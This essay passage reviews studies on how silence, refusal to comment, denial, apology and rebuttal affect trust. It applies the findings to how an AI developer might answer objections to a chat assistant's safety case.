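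People who read AI safety claims are probably more like the receivers who got no feedback. They rarely find out what a developer left unsaid, and may have to wait years for an incident or a leak to reveal it. But nobody in the game pointed out that information was missing, as a public objection does, so readers who see an objection may be more suspicious than the receivers were.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

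*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared reticence with apologies and denials in two experiments. The paper defines reticence as a statement that the accused cannot or will not confirm or deny the allegation.

In the first experiment, 102 graduate business students watched a recorded job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some students heard that the error was a deliberate attempt to understate a client's income, and others that the applicant had not known the tax rules well enough. The applicant then apologised, denied the accusation, or declined to say whether it was true, saying the details should stay confidential.

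The second experiment, with 241 undergraduates in Singapore, used invented news reports about a chief executive who had asked employees to take a pay cut and promised to give up some stock in return. According to anonymous sources, the executive received the stock anyway. This time, the executive who refused to comment cited legal issues. The table shows how participants rated the accused person's integrity; higher numbers mean more trust.

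| Accusation | Apology | Denial | Refusal to confirm or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant acted dishonestly | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Accountant made an incompetent mistake | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Executive acted dishonestly | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Executive made an incompetent mistake | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

Denial worked best against a charge of dishonesty, and apology worked best after a mistake. Ferrin and colleagues attribute this to how people judge character. People take one dishonest act as a sign that somebody is dishonest, so admitting it does great damage. They also know that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so an apology that promises improvement can restore trust.

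Refusing to comment was never the best response. It lowered perceived integrity by 0.71 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second, compared with the better of the other two responses. At a difference of half a standard deviation, the average person in the higher group gave a better rating than about 69% of the lower group. In the second experiment, refusal did no better than the worse of the other two responses. However, the executive's denial of dishonesty was not significantly more effective than a refusal.

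The refusals did harm even though many participants accepted the reason. In the second experiment, the median participant rated the refusal 4.33 out of 7 for legitimacy and appropriateness, slightly above the midpoint. An AI developer that declines to discuss a jailbreak because the details would help attackers could therefore lose trust even among people who agree with its decision.

These experiments are less informative about a developer that ignores its critics, because every accused person gave some response. Saying nothing might look worse than an open refusal, or people might not notice it. The participants also could not check whether the accusation was true, so a false denial would have earned as much trust as an honest one. The developer of the chat assistant might gain trust by firmly denying that it had hidden bad test results, but the denial would not strengthen its safety case.

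The complaint that the laboratory trial was too short is closer to a charge of incompetence. The developer would come closest to an apology by admitting the weakness and narrowing the claim to what a novice can do in two weeks. If people judge companies as they judged the accountant, the developer should lose less trust this way than by insisting that the trial was long enough.

### Leaving an attack unanswered

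The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch came closer to testing complete silence. In 2019, they published six online experiments with 1,773 participants in total. Each participant heard or read an interview with somebody who rejected the science on vaccination or, in one experiment, climate change. For some participants, nobody answered the attack. The others also heard from an advocate for science, who replied in one of three ways:

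- With facts about the subject, such as a vaccine's safety record.
- By explaining the speaker's misleading technique, for example that demanding a 100% safe vaccine sets a standard no medicine can meet.
- With both.

The researchers measured attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion. The attack did the most damage when nobody replied. Compared with no reply, having an advocate present protected attitudes by 0.49 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.57. Replying with facts improved attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33, while explaining the attacker's technique improved each by 0.31. The researchers found no clear evidence that using both kinds of reply worked better than using one.

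The results varied with the topic and the audience. The attack on climate science worsened attitudes but had no detectable effect on people's intention to act. Attacks on vaccination influenced people more if they already had little confidence in vaccines or were American conservatives. But a reply that explained the technique used in the attack also especially helped conservatives.

A developer could use both kinds of reply. If a critic demanded proof that the chat assistant could never help a criminal, the developer could publish the filter's measured failure rate, or point out that no test could supply such proof. The second reply is easy to misuse, because calling a demanding critic unreasonable could persuade an audience even when it is unfair. Schmid and Betsch chose subjects on which the scientific evidence is overwhelming, so they knew the attack was wrong. Nobody has similar evidence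 for a new AI system, and in a safety case the burden of proof is on the developer.

The experiments therefore show that leaving an attack unanswered can reduce support for a true claim. They do not show whether an audience would notice when the attack was right and the reply was wrong. Replies have limits even against false attacks. Schmid and Betsch consider public debate "only one building block" in the fight against misinformation, as Singal notes in an article for the British Psychological Society.

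### Mentioning an objection without answering it

A developer can raise objections to its own claims, as developers do when they list limitations in risk reports. Communication researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments and one-sided if it leaves them out. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies of these messages, which had 20,111 participants in total, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

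Outside advertising, people found messages that mentioned and refuted objections more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, though not significantly less credible. An earlier 1991 review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found the same order for the three kinds of message, as did *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment that used 17 messages.

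This gives a developer that wants to persuade people an incentive to list only the objections it can refute. Suppose the developer admits in the chat assistant's safety case that the trial lasted only two weeks and that nobody knows what a longer one would show. Readers may find the safety case less convincing with this residual doubt honestly stated than with it left out. But if the developer lists only the objections it can refute, readers could mistake that list for a complete one.

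O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, including whether to mention the other side. On average, each choice made little difference to persuasiveness, and the researchers warn that writers cannot count on the effects even under conditions that are supposed to strengthen them. A developer would therefore lose little by admitting a doubt it cannot resolve, and readers would learn something they need to know.

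### How often scientists answer their critics

Laboratory participants usually see one accusation and one response. Medical journals offer a more realistic record, because readers can publish criticism of a paper and its authors can reply or ignore it. *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters* (Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2010) studied online responses to research papers in the medical journal BMJ, counting only substantive criticism, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) randomly sampled articles from 207 leading journals that accept criticism.

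| | BMJ, 2005–2007 | Leading journals, articles from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 350 | 2,066 |
| Papers that drew published criticism | 105 (30%) | 39 (1.9%) |
| Replies from authors | For 47 of the 105 papers (45%) | To 44 of 58 critiques (76%) |

The two reply rates are hard to compare because anyone could post a response on the BMJ's website, whereas most of the critiques in the later sample were letters that editors had chosen to publish. Hardwicke and colleagues found that authors were more likely to answer letters and commentaries than web comments. This fits the idea that authors answer prominent objections, but editors may also press them to reply to the letters they select.

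The BMJ study also gives a rough test of the disclosure argument. If authors kept quiet because they had no good answer, the unanswered criticisms should have been more serious. Editors gave answered and unanswered criticisms the same average severity, 2.2, so silence was not a sign of a more serious problem in this sample. However, the editors rated how much damage a criticism would do, not whether it was correct, so the unanswered criticisms could still have been right more often.

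A reply was not strong evidence that the critic was wrong, either. The editors thought the replies were fairly adequate, giving them an average score of 1.4, while the critics gave them 2.3, where a higher score means a worse reply. Both groups had reason to be biased, since the editors had accepted the papers and the critics had attacked them. In the later sample, authors insisted in 41 of 44 replies that their main conclusions were unchanged, but only four replies included a new analysis and only two included new data.

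*COMPare* (2019) examined what such replies contain. Its researchers had checked clinical trials against their original plans and written to journals about 58 trials that had not reported their results as planned. Many trial authors replied at length, but they often made inaccurate statements, attacked the critics personally or changed the subject. Two of the five journals rejected all of the project's initial letters, so the trial authors there had nothing to answer in print and readers could not have known that anyone had objected.

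### Whether silence cost the authors anything

Neither survey measured whether authors were penalized for not replying. Gøtzsche and colleagues did not follow the authors' later careers or citations. Hardwicke and colleagues found that only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction, but did not compare outcomes for authors who replied and those who did not.

The rules impose little penalty on authors who don't reply to criticism, and a journal has little leverage over them once it has published their paper. *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus* reports that the international committee that sets standards for medical journals says authors have an obligation to respond to substantive criticism. More than half of the criticised BMJ authors had not responded. *Readers' editor* (Payne, 2013) recounts that when a reader asked in 2013 whether the BMJ should make replies compulsory, its readers'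 editor asked how it could.

Authors behave differently while they still need an editor to accept their paper. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examined referees' comments on manuscripts that a journal later accepted. Authors made changes in response to 81.8% of the comments that called for a response, and usually explained why when they did not. They were less willing to make laborious changes, and did so for only 37.2% of requests for additional or alternative analyses. The figures exclude rejected papers, whose authors may have been less willing to make changes.

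The contrast suggests that an editor's power to refuse publication does more to get objections answered than the fear of losing readers' trust, and AI developers face no editor with that power.

### The case against replying

A reply can also do harm, but when Schmid and Betsch tested the fear that it will make people believe the objection more strongly, they found no evidence of this backfire effect, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines. Brewminate's *Talking to science deniers is not entirely hopeless* reports that even the researchers whose results made the idea popular no longer support it.

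A reply may also bring a weak objection to people who would never have heard it. The experiments on rebuttal did not test this, since every participant had already heard the attack. But a pilot study by Ferrin and colleagues shows that an accusation can do damage by itself. Participants rated the applicant's integrity at 4.93 before hearing an accusation of deliberately filing a false return and at 2.93 afterwards, although nobody had offered any proof. In the main experiment, the rating was still only 4.41 after a denial. The pilot and main experiment used different participants, so the comparison is rough, but people who hear both an accusation and its denial may end up less trusting than people who hear neither.

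Whether to reply therefore depends partly on how many people have seen the objection. Suppose a mistaken objection convinces 20% of the people who see it alone and 10% of those who see it with a reply. If 1,000 people have seen it alone, 200 are convinced. If a reply on the developer's home page then brought the objection to 50,000 people, 5,000 would be convinced. But if 100,000 people had already seen the objection, and the reply reached exactly those people, the number convinced would fall from 20,000 to 10,000.

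The developer can avoid much of this problem by replying where the objection appeared or directly to the person who sent it. The calculation also assumes the objection is mistaken. If it is right, the public is better off hearing about it, so a developer should not stay quiet for fear of amplifying an objection it has not yet investigated.

Another concern is that replying to objections takes time and rewards people for sending more of them. In a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Publication Review* (2010), a reader argued that anyone who wants researchers to answer more criticism should say what researchers should stop doing to make time for it, and added that "ignoring one's critics is often the path to progress." The article itself notes that popular papers attract many comments containing only praise or self-promotion, which can make important criticism hard to find.

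Lack of time could explain why the BMJ's authors answered fewer than half of the criticisms, but not why they were no more likely to answer the severe ones. Busy authors who chose carefully would have answered those first.

Gøtzsche and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, that journals could accept a paper only if its authors agreed to answer all comments. If an AI developer made such a promise, a critic who wanted to waste the company's time could easily exploit it by using a chatbot to keep inventing new objections. It is plausible that replies encourage people to send more objections, but there is no direct evidence of this because the experiments on trust were too short to test it.

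### The missing experiment on AI developers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests how an AI developer's silence or reply after criticism changes trust in its safety claims. The existing studies concern accountants, executives, vaccines and scientific papers. AI developers differ from all of these in ways that could raise or lower trust. Readers might discount a developer's replies because they know it profits from the system it defends, but they might also forgive its silence because they know it receives a lot of criticism.

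A researcher could test this by showing people the chat assistant's safety case with an objection and one of four responses: silence, a refusal to comment, a substantive answer or a revised claim. For each response, half the people would see a valid objection and half a mistaken one. The researcher would need about 175 people in each of the eight groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of them. Schmid and Betsch found effects of about that size for each kind of reply. Another version could tell participants that the developer had received 1,000 other objections, to see whether they take that volume into account, as a careful reader should.

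Comparing valid and mistaken objections would be the most useful part. If a confident reply raised trust equally in both cases, readers would be responding to the developer's having replied, regardless of whether the reply was right.
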